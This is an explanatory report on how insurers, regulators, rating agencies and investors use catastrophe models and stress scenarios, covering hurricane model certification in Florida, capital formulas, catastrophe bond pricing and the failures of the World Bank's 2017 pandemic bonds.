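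The cyber figures are much less reliable. Each insurer chose the cloud provider that mattered most to it, so the £9.2 billion combines failures at different companies and probably overstates the loss from any single outage. Insurers could name the provider for only a quarter of their cyber policies, and some of those answers came from modelers' assumptions about market share. An insurer that does not know which customers share a provider cannot measure the accumulated loss that the scenario is meant to reveal. The PRA also asked what would happen if courts did not uphold key policy exclusions. In the ransomware scenario, only 13 of 28 insurers reported additional losses, and the middle half of those reported increases of between 20% and 125%.

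In May 2026 the PRA ran its first live exercise, the Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test, which it had originally planned for 2025. Over three weeks, insurers had to respond to a market downturn, a ransomware attack on manufacturers, earthquakes, hurricanes and a major UK windstorm. KPMG's *PRA Dynamic General Insurance Stress Test* (2026) notes that they lacked the market data and messages from trade bodies they would have in a real crisis. According to *UK Insurers Urge Bank of England to Rethink 'Dynamic' Stress Test* (Seers and Tinson, 2026), the insurers asked the regulator to rethink the format, partly because of the heavy reporting demands.

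The PRA published its findings on November 23, and Business Quarter's *Insurance stress test exposes reinsurance dependencies* (2026) summarizes them. None of the 25 insurers fell below its required capital. Reinsurance reduced their insured losses by about 72%, and no single reinsurer was responsible for more than 10% of the losses from any event. But some insurers shared reinsurance with others in the same corporate group, so it was unclear how much each could collect if several made claims at once. Most insurers would have exceeded their internal risk limits without emergency measures such as new money from a parent company. The PRA did not test whether the parents could afford to help.

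The market downturn caused the largest fall in capital, from 183% of the requirement to 158%. Hurricane and earthquake models do not simulate financial crises, so insurers' catastrophe curves would not have included this risk. The PRA again found wide variation in estimates of cyber losses, which relied heavily on underwriters' judgment. It has no plans to repeat the test before 2029.

### Have scenario lists caught what models missed?

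The history of the Lloyd's list offers little evidence that its writers anticipate new kinds of disaster. Lloyd's created the list after three disasters had caused large accumulations, and it has continued to add scenarios after losses. In 2010, the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Five companies involved, including Transocean and Halliburton, had cover that ended up at least partly at Lloyd's, so the same syndicates could face claims from several companies over one accident. i-law reports that Lloyd's then asked marine liability underwriters for new scenarios.

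Scenario lists also become outdated. Lloyd's has used scenarios to monitor extreme shipping losses since 1995, but shipping has changed since then, according to IUMI, the marine insurers' international association. Lloyd's supplemented the scenarios with a model that calculates probabilities, to help underwriters estimate how much capital they need.

The PRA issued its Tampa scenario in May 2022, and four months later Hurricane Ian struck southwestern Florida with similar characteristics. The PRA had chosen its scenario well, but event sets already contained hurricanes on that coast. Comparing the scenario with Ian was more informative about water damage. Insurers attributed 22% of their scenario loss to storm surge, while modelers' first estimates for Ian attributed 9% to it. Gerken concludes from this and a similar comparison for 2019 that insurers had become better at including such damage.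 But early estimates often miss water damage, as they did after Katrina, so 9% may have been too low.

The strongest argument for scenarios is that people can write them for losses that nobody has modeled. Earlier floods in New Orleans provided enough information to write one for the city before Katrina, even though AIR's model left out such flooding. Lloyd's is now trying this with political and credit risks. The association of Lloyd's underwriting firms reported that work was under way in January 2026 on scenarios for a limited war in the South China Sea and a credit "doom loop" (LMA, 2026). One difficulty was that insurers classify their customers' industries differently, so their losses would be hard to add up. The US Treasury collects terrorism scenarios from insurers, and the Bank of England is considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector (Rees, 2026).

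## How model results entered capital rules, credit ratings and insurance rates

Regulators need to know how likely losses are to decide whether a hurricane premium is fair, and investors need the same information to assess a catastrophe bond, though Lloyd's can cap a syndicate's loss from a named disaster without it. Since the 1990s, regulators and investors have taken these probabilities from the models of a few private firms. Different uses rely on different parts of the exceedance curve. Insurance rates depend on the average annual loss, capital rules and credit ratings depend on one or more rare losses, and catastrophe bonds depend on the losses between two chosen amounts.

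### Florida's commission on hurricane models

Florida, like most states, reviews home insurers' rates, which by law must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. After Andrew, actuaries disagreed about whether a computer model was a sound basis for judging those rates. In 1995 the legislature created the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology, partly "to resolve conflicts among actuarial professionals", according to the section of the Florida Statutes on the commission.

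The argument continued despite the commission. Pielke and colleagues report that in the late 1990s the insurance commissioners of Florida and Texas recommended against giving models a formal role in setting rates. Critics called the models "black boxes", and nobody had systematically compared the losses they estimated with the long historical record. The modeling firms would not explain their methods at public meetings, because competitors could attend or read the transcript.

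Florida responded by having a team of outside specialists inspect each model at the firm's offices. Since 2005 the commission has also been able to discuss trade secrets in closed meetings, though it must vote in public. When state regulators review rates, they also use a public model developed at Florida International University. These steps help regulators more than homeowners, who still cannot check the calculation behind a premium if the insurer used a private model.

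The commission's *Hurricane Standards Report of Activities* (2025) sets out what a modeling firm must show. Its six groups of standards cover the firm's staff and general methods, meteorology, statistics, building damage, insurance calculations and software. The firm starts from the federal record of hurricanes since 1900 and must justify any change to it. Reviewers compare the model's simulated landfalls with the record for each stretch of coast, its winds with those of four real hurricanes, and its losses with insurers' claims. They also check the model's results for invented houses. For example, a timber house from 1980 with a gable roof and no shutters should do worse than one from 2007 with roof straps and protected windows. In October 2025 the commission added standards for firms that use AI, including AI that helps write the model's code.

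These are sensible tests of a model's parts, but none can confirm a 1-in-100-year loss. The commission therefore calls a model "accurate" if it meets the standards, and "reliable" if it gives statistically similar results each time it runs, without known bias. Several models can be accurate in this sense and still disagree. Heitfield found that, for the seven models Florida accepted in 2021, the standard deviation of loss estimates in the average ZIP code was 31% of the mean.

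In November 2025 five of the commission's twelve seats were vacant, including those reserved for a meteorologist and a statistician. The inspection team had specialists in both fields, but the team's members do not vote.

The commission accepts a particular version of a model for a limited time. When Moody's moved its hurricane model to a newer release of its software in 2025, it had to ask the commission to confirm that the results were equivalent. The acting chair did so in a letter that keeps the model acceptable until November 1, 2027 (Martin 2025).

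Insurers must use an accepted model in their rate filings and may not adjust it. An insurer that thinks a model overstates damage in two newly built communities, for example, can correct the figure for its own planning but not for its hurricane rates. The rule prevents good corrections as well as convenient ones. For flood insurance, the law explicitly lets insurers file a straight average of several models.

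The commission has also influenced which hurricane forecasts homeowners pay for. RMS submitted its five-year model in 2006 and later withdrew it. Clark wrote for the Society of Actuaries that the commission had accepted no near-term models by June 2009. This protected homeowners only partly, because the forecast still raised the cost of the reinsurance behind their policies.

The commission accepts some adjustments for climate. In 2023 it certified a model from Karen Clark & Company that included the effect of past warming on hurricane strength. The 2025 standards allow such adjustments, for natural variability as well as warming, if current research supports them. A modeling firm might argue that a five-year forecast qualifies, but it would have to justify any departure from the landfall record.

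Regulators outside Florida usually ask for less. They may require insurers to disclose which models they use, but do not typically certify or audit the models, Heitfield notes. In January 2001 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which state regulators write common rules, published a handbook to help them judge models in rate filings, according to the American Academy of Actuaries.

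### California admits wildfire models

California long barred insurers from using catastrophe models to set overall rate levels. An insurer could use a wildfire model to charge one homeowner more than another, but it had to use past losses to justify the total premium it collected. For home insurance, those losses were averaged over at least twenty years. Like ISO's old hurricane surcharge, this average was too low after a quiet period.

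In December 2024 California changed its rule to let insurers use reviewed wildfire models to set statewide rates. In return, insurers must offer more coverage in areas where fire risk has made it scarce. The usual target is 85% of the insurer's statewide market share, so a company that insures 10% of the state's homes would have to insure at least 8.5% of the homes in those areas. In 2025 the state's insurance department completed its first reviews, of models from Verisk, Moody's and Karen Clark & Company.

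Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, raised the old objection that homeowners would pay rates based on secret software. But a study of California rate filings by Boomhower and colleagues, cited by Heitfield, found that insurers with detailed wildfire models competed in dangerous areas. Those with cruder models charged more or stayed away, because they feared attracting the riskiest homes at too low a price. Allowing models in rate setting may therefore raise the average premium but also make insurance easier to find.

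### From a modeled loss to a capital requirement

Regulators also set a minimum amount of capital for each insurer. The US formula originally didn't directly consider where the insured buildings were. Two companies with the same premiums, claims reserves and investments could have the same requirement even if one insured houses only in Miami. Since 2017 the formula has included a charge for the insurer's modeled 1-in-100-year losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, after reinsurance.

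Suppose a model puts an insurer's 1-in-100-year hurricane loss at $300 million, and reinsurance pays $200 million of any loss above the first $100 million. The insurer would keep $100 million of the loss, and this is its hurricane charge. (The real formula adds a small amount in case a reinsurer fails to pay.) If its charges for all other risks combine to $150 million, the formula treats the two as independent and gives a requirement of:

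√(150² + 100²) = $180 million

An insurer with less capital than this must give its regulator a plan for repairing its finances. The hurricane charge adds only $30 million to the requirement, because the insurer is unlikely to suffer its worst hurricane in the same year as its worst losses from everything else.

The charge depends on the loss at a single return period, so it doesn't reflect how much larger a rarer loss would be. Here the reinsurance runs out at $300 million. If the probability of a loss falls with the square of its size, as it roughly does for hurricanes, the 1-in-200-year loss is $424 million. The insurer would have to pay $224 million of that, more than twice its hurricane charge.

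The European Union's Solvency II rules, in force since 2016, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. Most insurers calculate the requirement with a standard formula, in which regulators have set the catastrophe factors in advance.

For windstorms, the formula multiplies the value of insured property by a factor for each country, with adjustments for location. Suppose an insurer covers €20 billion of houses and the formula gives a loss of 0.1% of their value, or €20 million. The insurer then calculates its losses in two hypothetical bad years. In the first, two storms cost 80% and 40% of that amount, and in the second they cost 100% and 20%. Both years cost €24 million before reinsurance. But if reinsurers pay everything above €10 million per storm, the insurer is left with €18 million in the first year and €14 million in the second. Its windstorm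 charge is the larger figure, €18 million.

The formula lets a small insurer calculate its charge without licensing a catastrophe model, but it does not distinguish a sturdy house from a weak one in the same place. An insurer can instead apply to use an internal model, which usually contains a catastrophe model from an outside firm. The insurer remains responsible for the result. ProgramBusiness' *Cat Losses and Solvency II Drive Demand for Better Model Evaluation* (2011), an announcement by the broker Aon Benfield, warned insurers that they would have to explain their choice of model and show that they understood how it worked. Aon Benfield was selling help with this, but its caution was reasonable, because models had underestimated American hurricane losses for a decade, sometimes by half or more, and then overestimated losses from the 2010 earthquake in Chile.

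Florida has its own experts examine a modeling firm's secret model and forbids insurers to change it, while EU regulators expect insurers to understand the model and correct its faults. The EU approach makes better use of what insurers know about their own business, but a small insurer may have nobody able to challenge the modeling firm's meteorologists.

### How rating agencies use modeled losses

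A rating agency's test can matter more to an insurer than the legal requirement, because an insurer that meets the requirement can still lose customers if the agency downgrades it. The American Academy of Actuaries observed that a downgraded insurer often loses business immediately and that agents may refuse to renew its policies.

A.M. Best was using modeled losses in its ratings before Katrina, generally from a 1-in-100-year hurricane or a 1-in-250-year earthquake. After the 2005 season, it adopted the five-year forecast behind the $82 billion gap and put more weight on whether an insurer could survive a second disaster after paying for the first. Standard & Poor's (S&P), which had relied mainly on premiums, began applying a capital charge for reinsurers' modeled 1-in-250-year losses. S&P's current method tests insurers at several levels of stress, the mildest of which corresponds to a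 1-in-200-year loss.

A.M. Best's current score is the percentage of an insurer's capital left after subtracting the capital it needs for all its risks, including catastrophes. The agency calculates the score at several probabilities. It gives its highest assessment of capital only to insurers that score above 25 when the test includes a 1-in-250-year loss.

The table applies these tests to the same insurer, which has $500 million of capital. The figures exclude taxes and include an assumed $200 million of charges for other risks in A.M. Best's stricter test. The last column shows the results after the modeling firm raises its hurricane loss estimates by 50%, as RMS did for Louisiana in 2011, with no change in the insurer's policies or reinsurance.

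| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1-in-100-year loss before reinsurance | $300 million | $450 million |
| 1-in-100-year loss after reinsurance | $100 million | $250 million |
| US capital requirement | $180 million | $292 million |
| 1-in-200-year loss after reinsurance | $224 million | $436 million |
| 1-in-250-year loss after reinsurance | $274 million | $512 million |
| A.M. Best score | 32 | −10 |

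Reinsurance magnifies the change because the reinsurers' share stays at $200 million when the modeled loss rises by half, so the insurer's own 1-in-100-year loss rises by 150%. The insurer still has 1.7 times the capital the law requires, but its rating is at risk. To restore its old score, it would need about $237 million of additional reinsurance or a lot of new capital.

### How investors price catastrophe bonds

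For a catastrophe bond, a modeling firm estimates the expected loss, which is the share of the investors' money that will be lost in an average year. The firm takes the yearly chance that losses will exceed each amount the bond covers, and averages those chances. If investors put up $100 million for a bond that pays an insurer for losses between $100 million and $200 million, a loss of $150 million would cost them half their money.

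If the insurer's 1-in-100-year loss is $100 million, investors have a 1% chance each year of losing something. If the probability of exceeding a loss falls with the square of its size, they have a 0.25% chance of losing everything, and their expected loss is 0.5% a year. A second model that doubles the 1-in-100-year loss to $200 million quadruples these figures to 4%, 1% and 2%.

Investors receive interest on their money, which the bond keeps in safe assets, plus a spread that the insurer pays. They often compare bonds by dividing the spread by the expected loss. A 3% spread is six times this bond's expected loss under the first model but only 1.5 times under the second. After expected losses, investors would earn 2.5% or 1% on top of the interest.

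The spread also has to compensate investors for the chance of losing most of their money at once, so no fixed multiple of expected loss is right for every bond. The spread depends too on how much money investors want to put into such investments. Investors can use modeled expected loss to compare a Florida hurricane bond with a Japanese earthquake bond, but it does not determine the price. Bond prices did not change after RMS's 2011 model update, for example.

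### Insurers' reasons to prefer one model over another

When regulators accept several models, an insurer can lower its capital requirement and help its rating by choosing one that estimates low losses. In the Texas comparison of four models, the highest 1-in-100-year loss was 46% above the lowest, so the choice could substantially change an insurer's capital requirement.

US regulators try to prevent insurers from choosing a model just to lower their capital charge by requiring them to confirm that the charge uses the same data and assumptions as their internal risk management. This requirement is hard to enforce because an insurer could use the model with the lower loss estimates for both purposes. Heitfield cites some evidence of similar behavior from research on mortgage securities and Florida insurers, which showed that when rating agencies disagreed, firms chose the most favorable one.

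Regulation of insurance rates creates the opposite incentive. In a mathematical argument, Heitfield assumes that a regulator caps premiums at a fixed margin above the expected loss in the insurer's chosen model. If the cap is low enough to hold prices down, every insurer gains by submitting the accepted model with the highest expected loss, whatever it believes about the risk.

Suppose the accepted models' estimates of a house's average annual loss have a mean of $1,000 and a standard deviation of $310. A model one standard deviation above the mean supports a charge of $1,310, while one standard deviation below supports only $690. The insurer could not choose the higher figure if the regulator set the cap with its own model. Florida probably does some of both, because its regulator has the public model but also considers what insurers submit. Heitfield suggests that states could require insurers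 to file a blend of models.

In *82 billion prediction* (2010), Pielke argued that RMS should stop issuing five-year forecasts and let its clients decide which possible futures to include. This would have reduced the influence of one firm's forecast. But once a regulator or rating agency relies on the results, choosing the assumptions also lets clients choose their capital requirement.

### Shared errors and better comparisons

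Official use of a model means that one error can weaken several protections that seem separate. If a model understates damage by 30%, an insurer that relies on it will charge too little and buy too little reinsurance. Its regulator will require too little capital, its rating will be too high, and investors in its catastrophe bond will accept too low a spread. When a hurricane exposes the error, all these protections fall short at once, probably at many companies.

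Correcting an error can also disrupt the market. In 2011 the new RMS model implied sizable rate changes in some areas, Insurance Journal reported, and some in the industry expected insurers and reinsurers to revise their prices and the business they accepted. If many insurers use the same model, an increase in its loss estimates leads them all to buy reinsurance at the same time, and the reinsurers may have raised their own estimates for the same reason.

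However, the new estimate may be right, in which case the insurers were already short of capital before the update. In the example above, the insurer needs another $150 million of reinsurance to bring its US capital requirement back to the old level. Under the new model, reinsurers would expect to pay out $2.25 million a year on that cover. If they charged three times this amount, the insurer would pay $6.75 million a year. Its customers would bear that cost, but it is small compared with the cost of the insurer failing after a hurricane.

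Having no official model is also worse than it may seem. A capital requirement based on a modeled 1-in-100-year loss, even if the estimate was wrong by half, would have forced the nine insurers that Andrew ruined to raise more capital, buy reinsurance or stop selling near Miami. Regulators could have seen the danger without a model, but a formula would have required them to act on it.

Nobody has measured how much of the capital and reinsurance insurers have added since 1992 is due to these rules. Higher property values, new reinsurers and the memory of Andrew would have increased both anyway. The rules' benefit is clearest for thinly capitalized insurers whose owners had little reason to protect customers, since those insurers were the least likely to act on a model voluntarily.

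### Weinkle and Pielke on the politics of models

In *The Truthiness about Hurricane Catastrophe Models* (2017), Weinkle and Pielke question whether official models can do what regulators ask of them. They criticize the demand that insurance prices reflect the "true" risk, which assumes that science can measure the risk accurately and that the measurement should decide the price. They argue that scientific theories of hurricane risk conflict, so modelers must choose among them, partly according to the results they prefer. A dispute over who should pay for living on the coast then becomes a technical dispute over a model.

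Florida's experience supports much of this. The law requires the commission to resolve conflicts among actuaries, which it can do by accepting a model whether or not the model predicts well. The commission comes close to admitting this in its definition of accuracy. An agreed number is useful because insurers have to charge something each year, but it can also hide a political choice. If two accepted models differ by 30% for a coastal town, no existing scientific test can show which premium is fair.

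The argument explains less well why modelers choose as they do. Heitfield also attributes the disagreement to methods and judgment, but judgment need not be political. An engineer with few claims from a certain kind of roof must still estimate how it will fail. Some of these choices can also be tested, as when modelers revised their damage estimates after Hurricane Ike. The argument fits storm frequency better than damage, because the landfall record leaves modelers more freedom in estimating frequency and their clients had money at stake in the estimates.

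In *The Prediction Racket*, Weinkle (2013) argued that Florida officials turn to models to reduce their uncertainty about future losses, and that the process identifies ever more risk. The five-year forecasts fit this description, but other changes do not. RMS's 2011 update lowered its loss estimates for Florida homes by 11%. In Heitfield's data, the seven models' average annual loss rose only from $4.21 to $4.25 per $1,000 of insured value between 2019 and 2021, and the spread among them narrowed slightly.

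The commission says the models it accepts use sound methods and the best science currently available, and that it revises its standards as the science improves. This answers the charge that the models are arbitrary but leaves open who should bear the cost when sound models disagree. Weinkle and Pielke want the public to debate that directly, as a question about how to run an insurance system, instead of waiting for a model to settle it.

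## Pandemic models and the World Bank's pandemic bonds

Hurricane modelers can check their storm frequencies against more than a century of landfalls. Before COVID-19, pandemic modelers had only four influenza pandemics since 1900 to work from (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009). They still built event sets and exceedance curves, and in 2017 the World Bank relied on one of their models to sell $320 million of catastrophe bonds, whose investors would lose money if a serious epidemic struck. The bonds paid nothing for the second-largest Ebola outbreak on record, and paid for COVID-19 only after countries had reported about 750,000 cases.

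### From simulated outbreaks to life insurance claims

A pandemic model's event set is a list of simulated outbreaks. For each one, the modeler draws a pathogen, a starting place, and values for how easily the disease spreads and how often it kills. The program then calculates how many people in each country fall ill and die, using travel data to estimate how soon the infection crosses each border.

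Modelers usually express transmissibility as R₀, the average number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. In the simplest epidemic model, the share z of the population that eventually catches the disease satisfies:

z = 1 − e^(−R₀z)

If R₀ is 1.5, z, the share of people who are eventually infected, is 58%. If 0.25% of infected people die, the pandemic kills about 1.5 people per thousand. A life insurer that covers a million people for $100,000 each would pay about $146 million in extra claims, assuming its customers die at the same rate as everyone else. Doubling the lethality doubles the claims, but doubling R₀ to 3 raises them by only about 60%, because most people already catch the disease when R₀ is 1.5.

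Two pandemics with the same death toll can also cost a life insurer very different amounts, depending on the victims' ages. The 1918 influenza killed many young adults, while COVID-19 killed mostly older people, who tend to have less life insurance. An insurer that sells annuities as well, which pay an income for life, recovers some of its losses when older customers die.

Four pandemics occurred from 1900 to 2019, an average of one every 30 years, but with so few events the true average could be anywhere from about 12 to 110 years, at 95% confidence. For a pandemic as deadly as that of 1918, which happened once in those 120 years, the range is far wider, from about 22 years to more than 4,000. Coronaviruses had caused no known pandemic. SARS had killed about 800 people in 2002 and 2003, and MERS, first identified in 2012, had never spread widely. A modeler had to judge how likely it was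 that a coronavirus would someday emerge that was as deadly as those two but spread more easily.

The models mostly calculated illness and death, because life and health insurers were the main buyers. They generally left out the cost of governments closing restaurants, canceling events and ordering people to stay at home. Including strict lockdowns would have lowered the estimates of life insurance claims and raised the estimates of claims from businesses that had lost income.

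### The bonds of 2017

The World Bank designed its Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility after the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when money arrived slowly. In *The devil's in the detail* (2025), Tacheva, Brown and colleagues cite World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that an effective response would have cost $5 million in the first month, $71 million three months later and $490 million one month after that. According to Euromoney's *Saving the world, one bond at a time*, the World Bank thought the new facility could have raised about $100 million by July 2014.

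Japan and Germany paid the premiums, and any payout would go to the world's poorest countries as grants. A separate "cash window" of donors' money could help with outbreaks that did not meet the bonds' conditions. The World Bank sold the bonds in two classes and added $105 million of swaps, contracts that transferred the same risk without a bond (World Bank 2017). AIR, the firm Karen Clark founded, was the only modeler. The modeled figures below come from Artemis' *IBRD CAR 111-112*, which recorded them when the sale began.

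| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases covered | Influenza, coronaviruses | Ebola and other filoviruses, coronaviruses, Lassa fever, Rift Valley fever, Crimean-Congo hemorrhagic fever |
| Bonds | $225 million | $95 million |
| Swaps | $50 million | $55 million |
| Yearly interest on the bonds | LIBOR + 6.5% | LIBOR + 11.1% |
| Modeled chance of any loss in a year | 4.92% | 9.44% |
| Modeled expected loss in a year | 3.57% | 7.74% |
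| Most that investors could lose to a coronavirus | 16.67% | 100% |

LIBOR was then the standard rate at which banks lent to one another. Over the bonds' three-year term, AIR's figures implied a 14% chance that Class A investors would lose something and a 26% chance for Class B.

Artemis lists the price of the cover as 6.9% a year for Class A and 11.5% for Class B. Both are 0.4 percentage points above the margins in the table, probably because the World Bank can borrow for slightly less than LIBOR. If the swaps cost the same as the bonds, the donors owed about $36 million a year for the cover, or 1.7 times its expected payout of about $21 million.

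Most of Class A's losses in AIR's model must have come from influenza, because a coronavirus could cost investors at most 16.67% of their principal, while the average modeled loss, when there was one, was 73%. If an influenza pandemic always cost investors everything, the expected loss and the chance of any loss imply a 3.3% yearly chance of influenza triggering the bonds and a 1.6% chance for a coronavirus. If influenza sometimes cost them less, the coronavirus figure must be lower still. The influenza figure is the same as the historical rate of four pandemics in 120 years.

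### Why the bonds paid nothing for Ebola

The World Bank based payouts on measurements of the epidemic instead of on actual losses, so that money could be paid before anyone counted the damage. This method is called a parametric trigger. It creates basis risk, the chance that a payout will not match the loss. In *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan divide basis risk into false positives, in which investors pay for an event that did little damage, and false negatives, in which an event does real damage but does not meet the conditions for a payout.

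The bonds' 386-page prospectus set the payout conditions for each disease, according to Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020). A payout for Ebola required at least 250 deaths, at least 20 deaths in a second country, and a growing number of cases. If between 250 and 750 people died, Class B investors would lose 30% of their principal, or $45 million including the swaps.

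The Democratic Republic of the Congo declared an Ebola outbreak in its northeast in August 2018. By December, Artemis reported 296 deaths, all in that country. When the disease reached Uganda in June 2019, almost 1,400 people had died, enough for investors to lose 60% of their money, or $90 million, if the bonds' other conditions were met. Artemis wrote then that a payout still depended on the outbreak's growth rate. The bonds also required 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people had died in Uganda. Deaths there never reached 20, and the bonds paid nothing for an outbreak that eventually killed more than 2,200 people.

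The contract worked as written. Madhav and colleagues point out that the World Bank designed the bonds for epidemics that affect several countries, and they argue that critics should have questioned that choice instead of the trigger. But the choice and the trigger are hard to separate, because the facility was meant to release money early enough to contain an outbreak, and a rule that requires 20 deaths in a second country releases it after containment has failed.

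That rule suited the 2014 epidemic, which spread through Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone within months. Madhav and colleagues warn against building a trigger around the most recent disaster, and the Ebola conditions look like an example of this. However, the bonds also covered diseases such as Rift Valley fever that had never caused a large international emergency.

The cash window filled part of the gap. It provided $11.4 million for a smaller Congolese outbreak in 2018 and $50 million for the large one in 2019, according to the World Bank's *Fact Sheet* (2020).

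### When COVID-19 met the conditions

For a coronavirus, Class B required 250 deaths and Class A more than 2,500, according to Next Finance's *The Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*. Both classes also required 20 deaths in each of at least two countries, a wait of 12 weeks from the start of the outbreak, and growth in the number of cases across all countries eligible to borrow from the World Bank. Laboratories had to have confirmed more than 20% of the cases.

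Deaths in China alone had passed 2,500 by late February 2020. Zhu's *Review of the World Bank Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility (PEF) Pandemic Bond* gives the dates of several of the other steps, and the World Bank gives the rest.

| Date | Step | Days since the start |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2019 | Official start of the outbreak under the contract | 0 |
| February 27, 2020 | Iran reports more than 20 deaths | 58 |
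| March 24 | The 12-week wait ends | 84 |
| March 31 | Cases are growing, so the last condition is met | 91 |
| April 16 | AIR's report confirms the growth | 107 |
| April 27 | The facility divides $195.84 million among 64 countries | 118 |
| September 30 | The last of the money has reached them | 274 |

COVID-19 therefore met every condition on March 31, but nobody could know this until April, because AIR needed data from that week and the next to calculate growth. AIR's earlier report, around April 9, had found that the growth condition was not yet met. Artemis suspected that this was because the calculation included China, where new cases had fallen sharply.

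If new cases in one country fall from 20,000 a week to 1,000, while combined new cases in sixty other countries rise from 100 a week to 10,000, the overall total falls by 45%, even though weekly cases in the sixty countries have grown a hundredfold. AIR's formula was more complicated, but any measure of total growth has the same weakness. China's success in containing the virus may have delayed help for countries that were just starting to see cases.

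Dropping the 12-week wait might therefore not have brought the payout forward by much. The death and border conditions were met by the end of February, but cases in China were already falling then, so the growth condition might still have blocked the payout. The World Bank loosened two other rules in early March. Zhu reports that it stopped requiring a poor country to have 20 deaths before applying for aid. It also let middle-income borrowers count toward a condition that had required at least one of the poorest countries to be affected.

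### Who gained and who lost

Class B investors lost everything, $95 million on the bonds and $55 million on the swaps. Class A investors lost 16.67%, or $37.5 million on the bonds and $8.34 million on the swaps. The 64 countries each received between $1 million and $15 million, about $3.1 million on average.

The World Bank put the donors' total premiums at $107.2 million, so the payout was 1.8 times that amount. Bondholders had collected about $70 million in interest above LIBOR by mid-April 2020. Class A holders received about $41 million of it, slightly more than they lost on the bonds, while Class B holders received about $29 million, less than a third of their loss.

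Before the payout, the bonds' terms had looked very generous to investors. Tacheva and colleagues cite an estimate by Global Health Advocates, a campaign group, that investors could have made up to $64 million by July 2019. The margin above LIBOR comes to about $50 million over the two years to July 2019, so the estimate probably includes interest that investors could have earned elsewhere. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, objected that the terms meant waiting "for people to die" and that making the bonds attractive had meant making a payout unlikely. Lawrence Summers, a former chief economist of the bank, called the facility "an embarrassing mistake".

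The World Bank answered that the bonds, like any other insurance, protected against the worst case. Mukesh Chawla, its adviser on pandemic financing, told FA Magazine that the facility was meant to help after an initial outbreak but before large-scale aid arrived (*Investors Cash In On Ebola Bonds That Haven't Paid Out*). The bank also noted that when the conditions were met, the poorest countries had only 4,653 cases, 0.62% of the world total, so the money came early for them.

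Many of those countries could test very few people, which weakens that last argument. Meenan, of the Centre for Disaster Protection, adds in *The future of pandemic financing* that the 4,653 cases came from 59 countries, a clear sign of a widespread crisis. Most of the delay came after the bonds had released the money, when the countries waited up to five more months to receive it.

Comparing premiums with payouts doesn't settle whether the bonds were good value either, because the result for any insurance depends on whether a disaster has happened yet. In advance, the donors could expect to pay about $108 million over three years for an average payout of about $64 million. If they had put the premiums into the cash window, they would have had more to spend in most three-year periods, with no conditions about a second country, but the premiums alone could not have provided $196 million for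 COVID-19. The bonds made sense only if the donors valued a large sum in a rare crisis more than a smaller, more flexible sum in every crisis.

### Was the model or the contract at fault?

The bonds did not pay for Ebola in Congo because of the contract's rule about a second country, which even a perfect pandemic model would not have changed. The 12-week wait and the cap on coronavirus losses in Class A were also contract terms. AIR's job was to estimate how often outbreaks would meet these terms, and its estimates could have been accurate even for a contract that almost never paid when countries needed money.

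The contract and the model affected each other through the price. Suppose the World Bank had dropped the second-country rule and the growth condition for Class B, and this had doubled the expected loss. At the same multiple of expected loss, the yearly premium for Class B would have risen from about $17 million to $35 million. The donors would have had to pay more or buy less cover.

The reason for the growth condition is less clear. Madhav and colleagues suggest that it gave investors evidence that an epidemic was still getting worse, so the money would still be useful when it arrived. Meenan agrees that it lowered the premium by making payouts rarer, but doubts that investors asked for it, because it made their risk harder to understand. He also thinks that a slightly different pattern of reported cases could have kept the bonds from paying for COVID-19 at all.

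Simpler triggers have problems too. Madhav and colleagues imagine a contract that pays once Nipah virus, which is often fatal, has killed 20 people. Forty people catch it and 19 die within three weeks. The last patient dies a week later, triggering the payment just as the outbreak ends. Investors would call this a false positive, while the country would say it had already spent the money. Zhu would replace fixed conditions with a panel of epidemiologists who decide on payment. A panel can act faster, but investors could not calculate their chance of losing money, so the funds would have to come from governments.

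COVID-19 is weak evidence that AIR's model had the frequency wrong. The bonds' figures implied at most a 4.8% chance that a coronavirus would trigger Class A within three years, or about 1.6% a year. If the true yearly chance were 5%, the three-year chance would be 14%, about three times as high. Someone who had thought the 1.6% figure four times as likely to be right as the 5% figure should therefore still think it slightly more likely after the pandemic.

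### What COVID-19 cost insurers

The European Union's standard capital formula requires life insurers to be able to survive a year in which an extra 1.5 of every thousand insured people die. In the United States, 529,000 more people died in 2020, the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, than in 2019, or about 1.6 per thousand of the whole population. In 2021 the increase over 2019 was about 1.8 per thousand.

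American life insurers paid about $90 billion in death benefits in 2020, 15% more than the year before, according to the American Council of Life Insurers. Deaths rose faster, by 19%, because insured people are on average healthier and better off than the rest of the population, and the oldest victims often had small policies or none. Payments reached $100 billion in 2021. The scenario was about the right size for one year of COVID-19 in a badly hit country, but it covers only 12 months, and the second year was worse.

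Other insurers had much less information. In May 2020, Lloyd's forecast that the pandemic would cost the world's non-life insurers $107 billion in claims that year. By January 2022, the broker Howden had counted about $44 billion in reported losses, 41% of the forecast. Canceled events accounted for some of these losses, and businesses that had closed on government orders claimed for lost income.

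The difference depended more on policy wording than on the virus. Most policies for lost income require physical damage to the property, and American courts generally held that a virus does not cause any. Many American policies had also excluded viruses since 2006, after SARS. In Britain, some policies covered closures caused by a disease nearby, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely for policyholders. An insurer with a perfect forecast of infections and deaths would still have needed to predict lockdowns and court rulings. Insurers had faced the same problem after Katrina, when their losses depended partly on whether courts would enforce flood exclusions.

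The usual way of spreading risk also fails for pandemics. A reinsurer can balance hurricanes in Florida with earthquakes in Japan, but a pandemic causes claims in every country at once and can lower the value of the reinsurer's investments too. Madhav and colleagues note that insurers sometimes exclude pandemic influenza for this reason.

### Pandemic cover since COVID-19

The World Bank was planning a second version of its facility in 2019, but it shelved the bonds in 2020 and closed the facility in April 2021. The trade paper GlobalCapital argued in *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet* that the bonds were badly designed but did not discredit insurance-linked securities in general. Even so, most of the public money has since gone into funds that do not depend on investors.

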